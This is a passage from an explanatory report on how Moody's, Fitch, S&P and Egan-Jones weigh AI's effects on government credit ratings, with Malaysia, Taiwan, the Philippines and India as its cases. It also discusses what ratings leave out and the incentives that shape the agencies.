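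India and the Philippines sell services and software, so the stress test gives some support to Moody's warning about displacement risks. But the test measures the risk to companies that owe money, and a contact-centre company could lose its good rating without harming the Philippine government's rating.

Egan-Jones, a much smaller agency, is far more alarmed than Moody's. Landymore (2026) reports in *Credit Rating Firm Says the Economy Is About to Be Obliterated* that the agency's commentary, "It's Over", called the disruption of the whole economy "all but certain". Egan-Jones expects firms that sell expertise by the hour to suffer first, and much of the Indian IT services industry works this way. It based its forecast on the quality and speed of the latest AI models, while Moody's looked for effects that had already appeared in India and the Philippines. The two agencies could therefore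 agree about how capable AI is and still sound very different.

### Has AI changed any government's rating?

Malaysia is the clearest case so far. On 1 December 2026 Fitch raised the outlook on the country's BBB+ rating from stable to positive. Xinhua's *Fitch upgrades Malaysia's outlook to positive, affirms BBB+ rating* (2026) lists investment in manufacturing and Malaysia's place in semiconductor supply chains among the reasons. Fitch expects the economy to grow by 5.3 percent in 2026, helped by demand for AI-related electronics and investment in data centres.

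Fitch has changed Malaysia's outlook but not yet its rating, and AI only partly explains the change. Fitch's BBB+ is one notch below the A3 that Moody's already gives Malaysia, so an upgrade would only match Moody's rating. Fitch expects growth to slow to 4.3 percent by 2028 and warned that weaker AI investment could hold growth back, according to Morningstar's *Fitch Revises Malaysia's Outlook to Positive on Semiconductor Strength* (2026).

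When Moody's affirmed Malaysia's rating in June, it expected the government's debt to stay broadly stable, with energy revenue helping and subsidies and borrowing costs hurting, Xinhua reported. These ordinary budget items still mattered even though Malaysia was benefiting from AI.

A higher growth forecast does not always lead to a higher credit rating. In July Fitch raised its forecast for Taiwan's growth in 2026 from 6.9 to 9.4 percent because of demand for AI, according to the Central News Agency's *惠譽上調台灣今年GDP成長率至9.4% 仍有3大潛在風險* (2026). Fitch kept the rating at AA, as 三立新聞網's *維持AA評等！惠譽上修台灣GDP至9.4% 4大核心關鍵一次看* (2026) reported. Fitch named weaker demand for AI as one of the main risks. One exceptional year is weak evidence that a government can repay its debts over the next decade, especially if the boom might end.

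As of early December 2026, no government was known to have been downgraded because of AI job losses. The Philippines, the first place to look for such a downgrade, kept its investment-grade ratings in August, according to *Palace cites investor confidence as Philippines retains investment-grade ratings* (Guay, 2026). S&P did cut its forecast for Philippine growth in November, but *S&P, Deutsche Bank cut growth outlook for Philippines* (Inosante, 2026) attributes this to sluggish public spending and concerns about governance.

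Governments' credit ratings were generally improving in 2026. By late November, Fitch had made 12 more upgrades than downgrades, including a net seven in emerging markets. The agencies' actions therefore show a favourable effect on one country that supplies the AI boom, but no visible effect on countries whose workers compete with AI or use it.

The lack of downgrades is only weak evidence that AI poses no danger, because a loss of outsourcing work would take time to show in tax revenue and exports, and Moody's method spreads changes in growth over ten years. Ratings include forecasts, so an agency that was confident of large losses could downgrade a country before they happened. So far none of the three big agencies seems that confident.

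### What a credit rating leaves out

Rating agencies judge whether lenders will be repaid, not whether workers are better off. Suppose Philippine firms stop hiring beginners, but their remaining staff handle enough extra work to keep revenue, exports and taxes the same. People who could no longer get a first job would be much worse off, but the debt ratio would not change, and neither would the rating unless the agencies feared unrest.

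A government that borrows to retrain displaced agents may help them considerably but have a higher debt ratio for several years.

Borrowers usually pay the agencies that rate them, which gives an agency a reason not to offend its customers. Governments might dislike an early warning about their most successful export industry. The agencies also earn fees from technology companies that borrow to build data centres, so they benefit if that borrowing continues. These incentives are a good reason to check Moody's statements against other evidence. They don't show that Moody's softened its remarks, and it has openly questioned whether AI investment will pay off.

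Other critics worry about fairness between countries. The United Nations Economic Commission for Africa's *Africa Sovereign Credit Rating Review* (2026) examines whether the big three agencies apply their methods consistently in Africa and elsewhere. Consistency will matter when agencies assess AI, because analysts have to judge effects that are not yet in the statistics. If they factor future gains from AI into Malaysia's rating, they ought to consider equally uncertain gains in Kenya.

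Moody's describes its ratings and opinions as "not statements of current or historical fact" in the legal notice attached to its presentation *Political Risk ABANA call* (2015). Its remark about India and the Philippines is an opinion of this kind.
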